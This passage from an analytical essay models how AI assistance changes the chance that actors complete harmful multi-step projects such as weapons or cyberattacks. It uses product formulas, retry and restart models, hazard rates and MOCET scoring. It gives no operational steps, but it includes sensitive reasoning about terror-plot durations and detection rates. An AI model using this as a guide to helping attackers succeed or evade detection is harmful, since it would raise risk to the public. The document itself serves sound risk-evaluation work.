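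Kremer's assumption of independence is stricter than the formula requires. In their cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues multiply the chance of each step *given that the earlier steps have worked*. A product of such conditional chances is exact even when the steps are related. The practical problem is that a study usually measures a step on everyone who attempts it, while the formula needs the chance for people who have already got through the steps before it, and they are probably more capable than average. (Failures with a shared cause, like second attempts after a failure, can change the answer a great deal.)

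Measurements of AI agents, which carry out long tasks themselves, suggest that multiplying success rates from separate tests can instead overstate the chance of success. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how such agents fail, reports that agents often get most individual actions right and still fail the whole task. One possible reason it gives is that many agents have trouble noticing an early mistake and undoing it. Their chance of remaining free of errors then falls faster than a constant failure rate per step would predict. For a person with an AI adviser, the equivalent would be a flaw in the plan that passes every early check and makes a later step much harder, which multiplying the separate success rates would miss.

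Some steps also allow alternatives. Kremer mentions a second pilot who takes over if the first fails. With a backup, the better one pilot is, the less the other's skill matters, which reverses the usual relationship. If two independent methods each work half the time and either is enough, the step works 75% of the time. If AI then raises one method to 80%, the step rises to 90%, a step uplift of 1.2-fold, compared with 1.6-fold when there is only one method. An actor with several ways to complete a step therefore has a better baseline and gains less from help with any one of them.

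### Which actors gain most

So far every actor has started with the same chance of success on each step. To compare actors of different skill, suppose AI halves the chance of failure on six of the ten steps for every actor.

| Chance on each step without AI | Chance on the six aided steps | Chance of finishing without AI | Chance with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
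| 10% | 55% | 0.00000001% | 0.0003% | About 28,000-fold | 0.0003 points |
| 50% | 75% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11.4-fold | 1.0 points |
| 75% | 87.5% | 5.6% | 14.2% | 2.5-fold | 8.6 points |
| 90% | 95% | 34.9% | 48.2% | 1.38-fold | 13.4 points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 90.4% | 93.2% | 1.03-fold | 2.8 points |

The relative uplift falls steadily as skill rises. The absolute uplift is tiny for the weakest actor, peaks for an actor who would complete each step nearly nine times in ten without help, and falls again for one who hardly needs help. The assumption is generous to the weakest actor, since advice that raises the success rate of a step from 10% to 55% would be remarkable, but that actor still fails more than 99.999% of the time.

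In an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, Wiblin (2026) similarly described the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. AI should help most where the curve is steep. Moulange agreed, and argued that safety testing has focused too much on novices.

But the people in the middle of the curve need not be of middling ability. Wiblin added that the curve shifts with the difficulty of the project, so only the most capable groups would gain much on the hardest projects, while novices might gain most on the simplest. The product formula gives the same pattern. In a five-step project where AI helps with three steps, the largest absolute gain goes to actors who have about a 77% chance of success on each step without AI, compared with 88% in the ten-step project. In a one-step project where AI halves the failure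 rate, the weakest actor gains most.

Researchers disagree about which of these people to study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a paper on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, leaves out people with medium or high skill because they already know enough to plan or carry out an attack. It argues that including them would make it hard to separate the effect of AI from their existing ability. People with no relevant skill are unlikely to succeed because they face barriers that compound at every stage.

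The first row of the table illustrates the second argument. The first argument is weaker. Someone who knows enough to carry out a project can still fail, as the actor in the 90% row does about two times in three without AI. Including skilled people also need not inflate the result, because comparing them with equally skilled people without AI would remove the effect of their existing ability. A better reason for the framework to exclude them is that most companies' safety policies focus on whether AI *newly* enables people who posed no credible threat before. That is a legitimate question, but its answer leaves out the thirteen points that a skilled actor might gain.

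The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes the opposite view. It predicts that states and similarly resourced groups will receive less relative uplift because their baselines are high, but suggests even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when such groups also have specialist staff and advanced equipment. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise.

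The skilled actor's 1.38-fold gain also applies only if they attempt the same project as before. With a 90% chance of success on each step, an actor has a 50% chance of completing about 6.6 steps in a row. That number of steps rises to 13.5 at 95% and 69 at 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same argument about AI models, which can complete much longer tasks with slightly higher accuracy per step. In its experiments, accuracy per step did not stay constant over a long task, so the step counts above are only a guide. In Kremer's model, the same arithmetic leads firms with better workers to choose more complicated products. A skilled actor with AI might likewise take on a more ambitious project, and a ratio for the old project would not measure this.

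The cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues give less support to a simple link between skill and uplift. They define "efficacy uplift" as the chance of a successful attack with AI divided by the chance without it. They found no strong correlation between this ratio and the attacker's level, which ranged from amateurs to the most capable state institutions. Most of the figures came from AI models playing the part of cybersecurity experts, not from observed attacks. The nine cyberattack models also differ in their targets and methods. If stronger attackers choose harder targets, their chances on each step may be no higher than an amateur's against an easy target, and the product formula would then predict no clear pattern.

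All of this treats skill as a single quantity. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2025) let each worker's skill vary by task and assume that workers use a machine for a task only when it is better at the task than they are. If people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others, weaker workers gain first. Once the machine is better than everyone at its task, each further improvement helps stronger workers more, because they are better at the remaining task.

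As AI improves, the larger benefit can shift from weak actors to skilled ones. Suppose a project has two steps, and a skilled actor has an 80% chance of success on each while a weak actor has 40%. Their chances of finishing are 64% and 16%. If AI can do the first step with a 60% chance of success, the weak actor uses it and rises to 24%, while the skilled actor ignores it. If the AI reaches 80%, the weak actor rises to 32% and the skilled actor stays at 64%. As the AI improves from 80% to 100%, the weak actor gains eight more percentage points and the skilled actor gains sixteen. A trial run in the early stage would show that AI helps mainly weak actors, but it would poorly predict the effect of the next improvement.

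Uneven skills change the outcome again. Suppose a third actor has a 20% chance on the first step and an 80% chance on the second. Their baseline is 16%, the same as the weak actor's. With AI that completes the first step 80% of the time, the weak actor reaches 32% and the uneven one reaches 64%, because the uneven one is better at the step the AI doesn't help with. Researchers who run trials often sort people by their overall results without AI, which would put these two in the same group.

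### MOCET and the size of its errors

The product formula is simple enough to turn into an automatic measure of risk. Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, do this for the instructions that an AI model writes. They treat each step in the instructions as a trial that either works or fails, and group steps with similar chances. If there are n₁ steps with chance p₁, n₂ steps with chance p₂ and so on, then

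chance that the whole procedure works = p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × … × pₘ^nₘ

For example, if four steps each have a 90% chance of success and two each have a 50% chance, the whole project has a 0.9⁴ × 0.5², or about 16%, chance of success. The MOCET score weights this chance by the number of casualties expected if the project succeeds.

Such a score is useful only if errors in the steps do not ruin the total. Kim and Potluri calculate that if the chances deviate by about 10%, the final score is wrong by only about 1%. Their derivation replaces all the different chances with their average, p, and asks how much the product changes. Some steps are above the average and others are below it, and to a first approximation these deviations cancel out. What remains is a smaller term that depends on their squares:

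relative error ≈ ½ × the sum, over all steps, of (deviation ÷ p)²

Their 1% figure comes from squaring a deviation of 10%. But the formula has a term for every step, and the 1% figure doesn't account for the number of steps. In a project of 20 steps, with half of them 10% above the average and half 10% below, the error is about 10%. For the total error to stay near 1%, a typical step would have to deviate by only 2% or 3%.

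An error of 10% would still be tolerable in a measure this rough. A more serious problem is that deviations cancel only if they are centered on the *correct* average. If an analyst overrates every step by 10%, the errors compound, and over 20 steps the result is too high by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. If the analyst underrates every step by 10%, the result is too low by a factor of about eight.

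Shared errors of this kind are likely, because all the estimates come from the same method. Kim and Potluri acknowledge that MOCET assumes correct information is enough to judge the risk. People can fail at a step even with correct instructions, so this assumption tends to push every estimate up. Kim and Potluri also assume that the actor cannot check facts or ask the AI again, which pushes the estimates down, though not necessarily by the same amount.

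Kim and Potluri describe their scores as order-of-magnitude estimates, so an error of up to about tenfold would not be surprising. Overestimating the chance of success on each step by 10% uses up most of that margin over 20 steps and exceeds it over 25. They also argue that the score is reliable for comparing safety measures, since it always rises when the chance of success on any step rises. This holds for a measure that only makes steps harder or only makes them easier, but if it makes some harder and others easier, the ranking again depends on how accurate the estimates are.

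Relative uplift is less sensitive than the score itself to errors in rating the steps. An analyst who overrates every step by 10% both with and without AI still gets the right ratio, because the error appears in both products and cancels. But if the analyst overrates only the six aided steps, and only in the estimate with AI, the error doesn't cancel, and the ten-step project's uplift appears to be 30-fold instead of 17-fold.

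## Fewer failures compared with faster steps

In the product formula, an actor gets one attempt at each step. Real actors can often try again, in which case a failure delays the project but doesn't end it. Delay can also cause failure, since a slow project is more likely to run out of money, lose its members or attract the police. Comparing faster steps with more reliable ones therefore requires estimating how much delay each failed attempt adds and how much delay raises the chance that the whole project fails.

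### Repeating one step or starting again

Suppose each of ten steps works 70% of the time, and AI raises this to 90% without making any step faster. In the *repeat model*, an actor who fails at a step does only that step again. A step that works with chance p takes 1/p attempts on average, so for n steps

expected step-attempts = n / p

Ten steps take an average of 14.3 attempts if each attempt has a 70% chance of success, and 11.1 if it has a 90% chance. If all attempts take equally long, the higher success rate makes the project 1.29 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same speedup for making six of the ten steps 1.6 times as fast.

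In the *restart model*, any failure sends the actor back to the first step. Let E(n) be the expected number of step-attempts needed to get n steps right in a row. The actor first has to get n − 1 steps right, which takes E(n − 1) attempts, and then tries the last one. With chance 1 − p that attempt fails and the whole job begins again, so

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(n)

Solving this for E(n) gives (E(n − 1) + 1) / p. Working up from a single step then gives

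expected step-attempts = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pⁿ

A ten-step project takes about 115 attempts in total if each step has a 70% chance of success, and about 19 if each has a 90% chance, a sixfold reduction. To save as much time through speed alone, AI would have to make all ten steps six times as fast.

Computer engineers met the same problem in machines that crash in the middle of a job. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a file transfer in which an error discards everything received so far. In its analysis, the expected number of restarts is the chance that an attempt fails divided by the chance that it succeeds. For the ten-step project, that is 34 restarts at 70% success per step and fewer than two at 90%.

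When AI helps with only six of the ten steps, the repeat model gives 12.4 attempts whichever six they are. In the restart model, help with the first six steps cuts the total from 115 attempts to 47, while help with the last six cuts it to 29, because a late failure destroys more finished work. If AI mainly helps with early planning, as Peppin and colleagues argue, it prevents the failures that take the least work to repair, at least when the actor notices them immediately.

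Many projects fall between the repeat and restart models. *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (2018) describes *checkpointing*, in which a failed job resumes from its last saved point. The repeat model has a checkpoint after every step, and the restart model has none. If each step has a 70% chance of success, adding a single checkpoint halfway through the ten steps of the restart model cuts the average number of attempts from 115 to 33.

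| What the actor must redo after a failure | Step-attempts at 70% | Step-attempts at 90% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failed step | 14.3 | 11.1 | 1.3-fold |
| Everything since the last checkpoint, with one halfway | 33.0 | 13.9 | 2.4-fold |
| Everything so far | 115 | 18.7 | 6.1-fold |
| All ten steps, because errors show only at the end | 354 | 28.7 | 12.3-fold |

### Noticing errors and affording another try

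In the last row of the table, the actor learns whether the project worked only from a final test. Every run therefore takes all ten steps, and the expected number of attempts is 10/p¹⁰. If this actor could notice each error as it happened, the expected number at 70% would fall from 354 to 115. An AI adviser that is good at diagnosis could therefore save a lot of time without making any step more likely to work.

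Industrial projects give some idea of how common failed work is. In *The Rework Cycle*, Cooper (1993) used simulation models of dozens of large development projects to estimate the fraction of work that nobody had to redo. This fraction corresponds to p in the repeat model, so a value of 0.2 means doing everything five times on average. It ranged from below 0.1 to 0.9. Commercial software needed the least rework, while military aerospace designs typically went through at least four extra rounds. Cooper, a consultant, notes that projects that run smoothly rarely hire consultants, so the average project probably does better.

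In an earlier article of the same series, *The rework cycle* (1993), Cooper separates productivity from quality, because a team can work fast and still produce work that someone has to redo. An AI might raise productivity but lower quality. Suppose it makes every step 1.6 times as fast but lowers each step's chance of success from 90% to 80%. In the repeat model, the project still takes about 30% less time. In the restart model, it takes 39% more, because the extra failures add more time than the faster steps save.

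In Cooper's account, the most damaging errors pass as finished work for months or years while other people build on them. Errors typically took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time planned for the original design to discover. One client had 1,000 people on a project that seemed to make no progress for a year. Cooper explained that reported progress could be about 70% at both the start and end of such a year, while true progress rose from roughly 30% to 60%. In Cooper's simulations, faster discovery shortened a project most when the quality of work was neither very high nor very low. When quality was very low, the corrections also contained new errors. A novice who fails at most things may therefore gain little from an AI that only points out mistakes.

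Estimates of how much harder a mistake is to fix when it is found late vary widely. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) studied systems comparable to a spacecraft or a military aircraft. It estimated that correcting a mistake in the requirements costs 3 to 8 times as much during design as it does during the requirements stage, 21 to 78 times as much during testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 times as much once the system is in use. But *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that late corrections did not consistently take more effort than early ones.

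The two results are compatible if the effort of fixing a mistake late depends on the field. Menzies and colleagues point out that the belief that mistakes become harder to fix over time dates from the era of punched cards, and that modern tools make existing code much easier to change. All their projects used one closely monitored development method, so the result may not apply to all software. Still, a programmer can keep every earlier version of a program, whereas someone who builds a physical object around a mistake may have to scrap it. The restart model is therefore a better guide to many physical projects, and the repeat model to much software work, including cyberattacks that are easy to retry.

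In both models, the actor can also continue forever. Suppose instead that any failure ruins the current run, and that the actor has enough materials and money for only a few runs.

| What the actor can afford | Chance of finishing at 70% | Chance at 90% | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 2.8% | 34.9% | 12.3-fold | 32 points |
| Three runs | 8.2% | 72.4% | 8.8-fold | 64 points |
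| One run, with one spare try at each step | 38.9% | 90.4% | 2.3-fold | 51 points |
| Unlimited runs | 100% | 100% | None | None |

In the last row, all the uplift is in time. In the other rows, some of it is in the chance of success, so a study that recorded only time or only success would miss part of the uplift. Results also vary widely around the averages. In the restart model at 70%, about one actor in twenty needs more than three times the average number of attempts. Asmussen and colleagues prove that the spread is even wider if the length of the job varies without an upper limit. A small but significant share of jobs then take many times the average, and people working to a deadline abandon those jobs.

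### How a modest time saving can raise the chance of success

A project's *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that it ends early because someone discovers it, its members abandon it or its money runs out. If the monthly hazard rate is h and stays constant, the chance that a project survives for T months is (1 − h)^T. Saving some months multiplies that chance by

relative uplift = 1 / (1 − h)^(months saved)

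Suppose a project takes 24 months and would certainly succeed if nothing stopped it. If AI makes it 1.29 times as fast, as Amdahl's formula predicts for the ten-step project, it takes 18.6 months.

| Monthly chance of ending early | Chance of finishing in 24 months | Chance of finishing in 18.6 months | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 82.9% | 1.06-fold | 4.4 points |
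| 5% | 29.2% | 38.5% | 1.3-fold | 9.3 points |
| 10% | 8.0% | 14.1% | 1.8-fold | 6.1 points |
| 20% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 3.3-fold | 1.1 points |

At a 20% monthly hazard, cutting a 24-month project's time by less than a quarter more than triples the chance of finishing. At a 5% hazard, the relative gain is much smaller, but the absolute gain is about eight times as large because more projects survive long enough for the time saved to matter. For a six-month project at a 20% hazard, the same 1.29-fold speed-up would raise the chance of finishing only 1.35-fold.

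The 3.3-fold figure also depends on the project taking exactly 24 months without AI. If the length is unpredictable, some actors without AI finish early by luck and escape most of the hazard. Suppose each of the ten steps takes a random time, with the same chance of ending in any given week however long it has already lasted. If the total still averages 24 months without AI, AI raises the chance of finishing from 1.4% to 3.1%, or 2.3-fold. If the whole project behaves like one such step, AI raises the chance from 15.7% to 19.4%, or only 1.2-fold, and the relative uplift can never exceed the speed-up. A modest time saving can therefore produce a large relative uplift, but mainly in projects that are long, risky and fairly predictable in length.

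Real hazard rates are hard to find because nobody records secret projects that came to nothing. *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) identified 35 plots between September 2001 and June 2011, of which 28 ended in arrest and seven in an attempted or completed attack. Kaplan estimated that the plots lasted 270 days on average. If arrests and attacks happened at constant rates, these figures would imply about a 9% chance of arrest each month. This is a rough figure for one kind of plot in one country, and the chance of ending early for any reason must have been higher, because Kaplan excluded plots that fizzled out.

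Kaplan had earlier modelled the race between plotters and investigators in *Terror Queues*, which treats plots as customers and undercover agents as servers. An undetected plot leaves the queue when its members carry it out or when an agent detects it. The chance of detection is therefore the detection rate divided by the sum of the detection and completion rates. IIASA (2014), a research institute in Austria, reported that in Kaplan's model, doubling the number of FBI agents would raise detection from 80% to 89%. The formula gives the same percentages, since agents detect four plots in five if detection is four times as fast as completion, and eight in nine if it is eight times as fast.

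Under the same formula, the share of plots that escape detection would rise from 20% to about 24% if plotters worked 1.29 times as fast and everything else stayed the same. This rise of about 1.2-fold is much smaller than the 3.3-fold figure because the model gives plots unpredictable lengths. But AI might also lead more people to begin plots. In *Terror Queues*, agents who are busy with known plots cannot look for new ones, so each plot would then have a better chance of escaping detection, including those whose members never used AI.

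A project can also face both retries and hazard. Suppose each attempt at a step takes a month and the project has a 5% chance of ending early every month. Raising the success rate from 70% to 90% on all ten steps, without making any attempt faster, then lifts the chance of finishing from 48% to 57% in the repeat model and from 10% to 43% in the restart model.

In the restart model, assistance raises the chance of success about fourfold. Putting the model's average completion times (115 months unaided, 19 months assisted) straight into the hazard formula gives chances of 0.3% and 38%, which overstates the uplift as nearly 140-fold. This calculation is wrong because it ignores the lucky actors who need far less than the average time, and they make up most of the unaided actors who finish.

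### When successes and failures cluster

Each attempt has so far been assumed to be independent of the others, but people who do well at one step tend to do well at the next. Suppose a project has ten steps, and half of all actors succeed 90% of the time on each step while the other half succeed only 10% of the time. The average success rate on each step is 50%, which would give a 0.1% chance of finishing if the steps were independent. But the capable half finish 35% of the time and the others almost never, so the average chance of finishing is 17%.

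Each step filters out mostly weaker actors, so the success rate rises from 50% on the first step to 82% on the second and 89% on the third. A study that measured every step on a fresh sample of actors would find 50% each time, and multiplying those rates would underestimate the baseline by a factor of nearly 180.

This error exaggerates relative uplift as well. Suppose AI halves the chance of failure on six of the ten steps.

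| Actors | Chance of finishing without AI | Chance with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50% on each step | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11.4-fold | 1.0 points |
| Half at 90%, half at 10% | 17.4% | 24.1% | 1.4-fold | 6.7 points |

Nearly all the gain in the second row goes to the capable half. Even if AI raised the weaker half's chance of success from 10% to 90% on each of the six steps, they would still fail more than 99.99% of the time, because their chance on each of the four unaided steps would remain 10%.

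Correlation has the opposite effect on retries. Huseby and Dahl prove both results in *STK3405*, a University of Oslo course on reliability, for components whose successes tend to occur together. A system that needs every component works at least as often as it would if the components were independent, while one that needs only one of several works at most as often. They point out that wrongly assuming independence therefore leads people to overrate a backup. If an average actor has a 50% chance at a step, two independent tries should succeed 75% of the time. With the mixed group of actors, the figure is 59%, because most actors who fail the first try also fail the second.

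In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) followed repeated attempts by medical researchers to win grants, entrepreneurs to sell or float their companies, and terrorist organisations to carry out deadly attacks. In all three settings, runs of failure lasted longer than chance would predict. Those who eventually succeeded improved along the way, but a similar number never succeeded despite trying just as often. The two groups performed about equally well at first, but their performance had begun to diverge by the second attempt.

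Yin and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each attempt has many parts. Actors who draw on enough of their past attempts keep the parts that worked and replace the rest. Others keep changing parts that were already good, so they work just as hard without improving. The repeat and restart models leave out this kind of improvement because they hold p constant from one try to the next. If AI helped an actor see which part had failed, it could make otherwise wasted retries useful.

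Hazard rates can mislead in a similar way. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. Later analyses, including one by Ord, found that this hazard seemed to fall as tasks went on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same fall. Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish such a mixture from a hazard that falls within each task. According to an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

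The same mixing can occur among secret projects. If half face a monthly hazard of 20% and half face 5%, the average is 12.5% in the first month but below 7% after a year, because most of the riskier projects have ended. If the hazard were a constant 12.5%, AI's time saving would double the 24-month project's chance of finishing, from 4% to 8%. With the mixture, the chance rises from 15% to 20%, a larger absolute gain but a much smaller relative one.

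### Failures that AI introduces

AI can also cause failures that would not have happened without it. On one task in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models often gave wrong answers. The AI group requested materials for that task sooner than the internet group but was about equally likely to request the correct ones. The researchers suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. If so, AI's mistakes would often pass unnoticed into later work.

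Flawed AI advice matters more for actors who were already likely to succeed. Suppose AI halves the chance of failure on six of ten steps, but in some projects it also introduces a flaw that ruins everything. For an actor with a 50% chance of success on each step without AI, the flaw would have to occur in 91% of projects to cancel the benefit. The figure is 28% for an actor with a 90% chance on each step, and only 3% for one with a 99% chance. Skilled actors therefore need more reliable advice for AI to be worth using, though they are also better able to catch its errors.

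Trying again does not help an actor who follows the same wrong advice each time. Reliability engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, defines the term as several failures with one shared cause. Such failures can defeat the purpose of backups. For example, suppose a step works 70% of the time and a third of its failures come from bad advice that the actor never questions. Two tries then succeed 86% of the time, compared with 91% if the failures were independent, and no number of tries can raise the chance of success above 90%. If all ten steps carry a separate risk of this kind, the project's chance of success can't exceed 35%, however many times the actor retries.

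Asking a second AI may not catch the first one's mistakes, because different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large dataset and 60% in another, about double the baseline or more. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In a small exploratory comparison of models from two companies on 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that both models gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence.

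Taking a vote among several models does not necessarily solve the problem. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Multiple-choice tests offer only a few ways to be wrong, so models may agree less often when they give open-ended advice. But an actor who treats agreement between two chatbots as confirmation will sometimes carry a shared error into the rest of the project.

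Actors who rely on the same model can also share its errors. If 100 actors each have an independent 2% chance of success, two succeed on average, and the chance that nobody does is 13%. Now imagine a 50% chance that the model has a flaw that makes every project fail, and a 4% chance of success for each actor if it doesn't. The average is still two successes, since four actors succeed on average without the flaw and none with it, but the chance that nobody succeeds rises to 51%.

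## How the bottleneck moves when some steps get easier

A project's *bottleneck* is the step that most limits it at a given moment. Most of the calculations so far left the unaided steps as hard as before, but an actor who gets help with some steps will usually change how they handle the others. They can spend the time they save on the steps that are still hard, hand several neighbouring steps to AI at once, or choose a different plan. Economists have modelled the first two responses for ordinary jobs, and some of their findings also apply to harmful projects.

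### Freed time goes to the remaining steps

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add a fixed amount of time for the worker to divide among the tasks to Kremer's model, in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better, an effect Gans and Goldfarb call *focus*. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can take more care over strategy.

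The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the arithmetic. A worker splits h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, so it equals a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. If machines take over k of the tasks and do them at quality θ, the worker has h/(n − k) hours for each of the others, and

output = θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

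Suppose a worker divides the day equally among four tasks, and a machine takes over one of them and does it exactly as well as the worker did. The worker can now spend a third of the day on each remaining task instead of a quarter, which raises the quality of each by a factor of 4/3. If output is the product of the task qualities, it rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.37.

| Tasks the machine does, out of four | Output if it matches the worker's original quality | Machine quality needed to break even |
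|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.37-fold | 42% of the worker's |
| 2 | 4-fold | 50% |
| 3 | 4-fold | 63% |
| 4 | Unchanged | 100% |

A machine can therefore be much worse than the worker and still raise output. In the second-to-last row, the worker has a whole day for one task and does it four times as well as at the start. Replacing the worker with a machine of the original quality, as in the last row, loses that improvement.

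Help with one task also changes the value of help with the next. Suppose each machine costs 1.45 times the worker's original output. One machine adds 1.37 times that output, which doesn't cover its price. Two machines add 3 times that output and cost 2.9 times it, so they are worth buying together. This is why Gans and Goldfarb expect people to adopt automation in bundles even when machines improve smoothly. Someone using a cheap chatbot mostly has to put in the effort of learning to use it well, and might sensibly ignore help with one step until help with a second became available.

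The same rule applied to six of ten steps gives a gain of (10/4)⁴, or about 39-fold. That figure can't be right if quality means a chance of success, because 2.5 times a 50% chance is 125%. It is safer to assume that extra time works like extra independent tries. A step with a chance p of success then succeeds with chance 1 − (1 − p)^t when it gets t times as much time. With 2.5 times as much time, a 50% chance rises to 82%, and the gain shrinks from 39-fold to about 7-fold.

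In the O-ring version of the ten-step project, where AI raised the chance of success on six steps from 50% to 80% each, the four unaided steps capped the chance of finishing at 6.25%. That cap assumed the actor spent no more time on those four steps than before. Now suppose AI takes over the other six steps entirely.

| Freed time that reaches the other four steps | Chance on each of the four | Chance of finishing | Relative uplift |
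|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.6% | 17-fold |
| Half | 70% | 6.4% | 65-fold |
| All | 82% | 12.0% | 123-fold |

If all the freed time reaches the four steps, the cap rises from 6.25% to 46%.

An adviser that only speeds up the six steps frees less time. A 1.6-fold speedup saves the actor 22.5 of the original 100 days. The actor can use this time to finish the project 1.29 times as fast, or spend it on the four hard steps. Each hard step then gets 15.6 days and succeeds 66% of the time, which triples the project's chance of success.

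It is less clear how much of the freed time goes to the hard steps. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) points out that most models let workers move effort freely between tasks. Only one of the papers it surveys makes moving effort difficult but still possible. One person working alone can probably move a lot of their time. A group with a different specialist for each step can move less, since the planner's spare time is of little use to whoever does the practical work. Some steps, such as waiting for a slow process to finish, don't respond to effort at all.

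Handing the easy steps to AI can also make the remaining steps harder. *Workflows and Automation* models jobs in which doing one task makes a person better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group has little or no effect on output, because people still do some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remainder raises output more. A novice who lets AI do all the preparation may similarly reach the hands-on stage without the understanding they would have gained by doing it themselves.

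### Handing over neighbouring steps together

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, look at the time people spend checking AI's work. In their model a person can do a step by hand, or let AI attempt it and check the result, repeating until the result is right. The person can also give AI a run of consecutive steps, which Demirer and colleagues call a *chain*, and check only what comes out at the end. If AI succeeds at the steps with chances q₁, q₂ and so on, then

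expected time for a chain = time to check the final step once / (q₁ × q₂ × …)

A longer chain fails more often, but each attempt needs only one check, however many steps there are. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time using AI on this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
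| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the person considers each step separately, only step 3 is worth giving to AI, which cuts the total time from 39 units to 35.4, a speed-up of 1.1 times. If AI does the three steps as a chain, they all succeed about 26% of the time, so the person needs 3.9 attempts on average and spends 4 units checking each one. The total is then 15.6 units, which is 2.5 times as fast as working by hand. AI does step 2 even though it usually fails at it, because doing that step by hand would break the chain and bring back the long first step.

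The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another of their examples, a project has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, no chain is worthwhile, so the person does everything by hand and the project takes 28 units. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both and the project takes 24.2 units, even though the number of such steps is the same.

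Chaining can also make the gains from better AI arrive suddenly. Demirer and colleagues model an easy step and a hard step, where AI's chance of success at each rises with a single measure of AI quality.

| AI quality | Best arrangement | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Both steps by hand | 14 |
| 0.7 | AI does the easy step | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both as a chain | 7.4 |
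| 1.0 | AI does both as a chain | 4 |

The person saves nothing until quality passes 0.5. They save 3.6 units as quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and another 6.4 from 0.9 to 1.0, most of it after the chain becomes worthwhile at about 0.92. Someone who tracked the project only up to 0.9 would see the gains flattening out.

The model assumes that a failed attempt wastes only the time spent checking it, so it fits some harmful projects much better than others. The assumption is reasonable for a program that AI can rewrite and rerun, but a failed physical attempt may also use up materials or damage equipment. In the three-step example, if each failure caused a loss of about 7.5 units on top of the check, the person would do better to go back to doing the first two steps by hand.

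The model also assumes that the person can recognise a correct result. In its long-run version, in which firms redesign jobs, a person needs only the skill to check the last step in a chain, because nobody handles the earlier ones. That could help a novice a great deal if the final result is easy to test, but if only an expert could tell a good result from a bad one, checking becomes the bottleneck.

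To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined lists of the tasks in US occupations with records of which tasks people gave to Anthropic's Claude. The lists don't give the order of the tasks, so the researchers asked a language model to supply it. Runs of AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than in 1,000 random shufflings but still short. After controls for the type of occupation or activity, AI use was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely for a task if AI also did the task just before or just after it, compared with an average of 13% across all tasks. AI use two tasks away made no clear difference.

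The prediction about scattered steps had weaker support. It held in a second dataset, of 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had recorded, but in the occupation data the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues attribute this difference to the business data's better record of the order. That is plausible, but the business data are weaker in another respect, because the AI labels had to be borrowed from the most similar occupational tasks. They also stress that these are associations, not causal effects. The average of 1.45 describes an early stage of adoption and probably understates what people hand over to AI now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents can already chain several capabilities, including operating laboratory equipment.

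### Changing the route

An actor can often reach the same result by more than one route. Suppose route A succeeds 1% of the time with or without AI, while AI raises the chance of success on route B from 0.1% to 1.7%. A study of route A alone would show no uplift, and a study of route B alone would show 17-fold uplift. An actor who picks the better route would take A without AI and B with it, so their chance of success would rise from 1% to 1.7%, and the actual uplift would be 1.7-fold.

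In general,

project uplift = chance on the best route with AI / chance on the best route without AI

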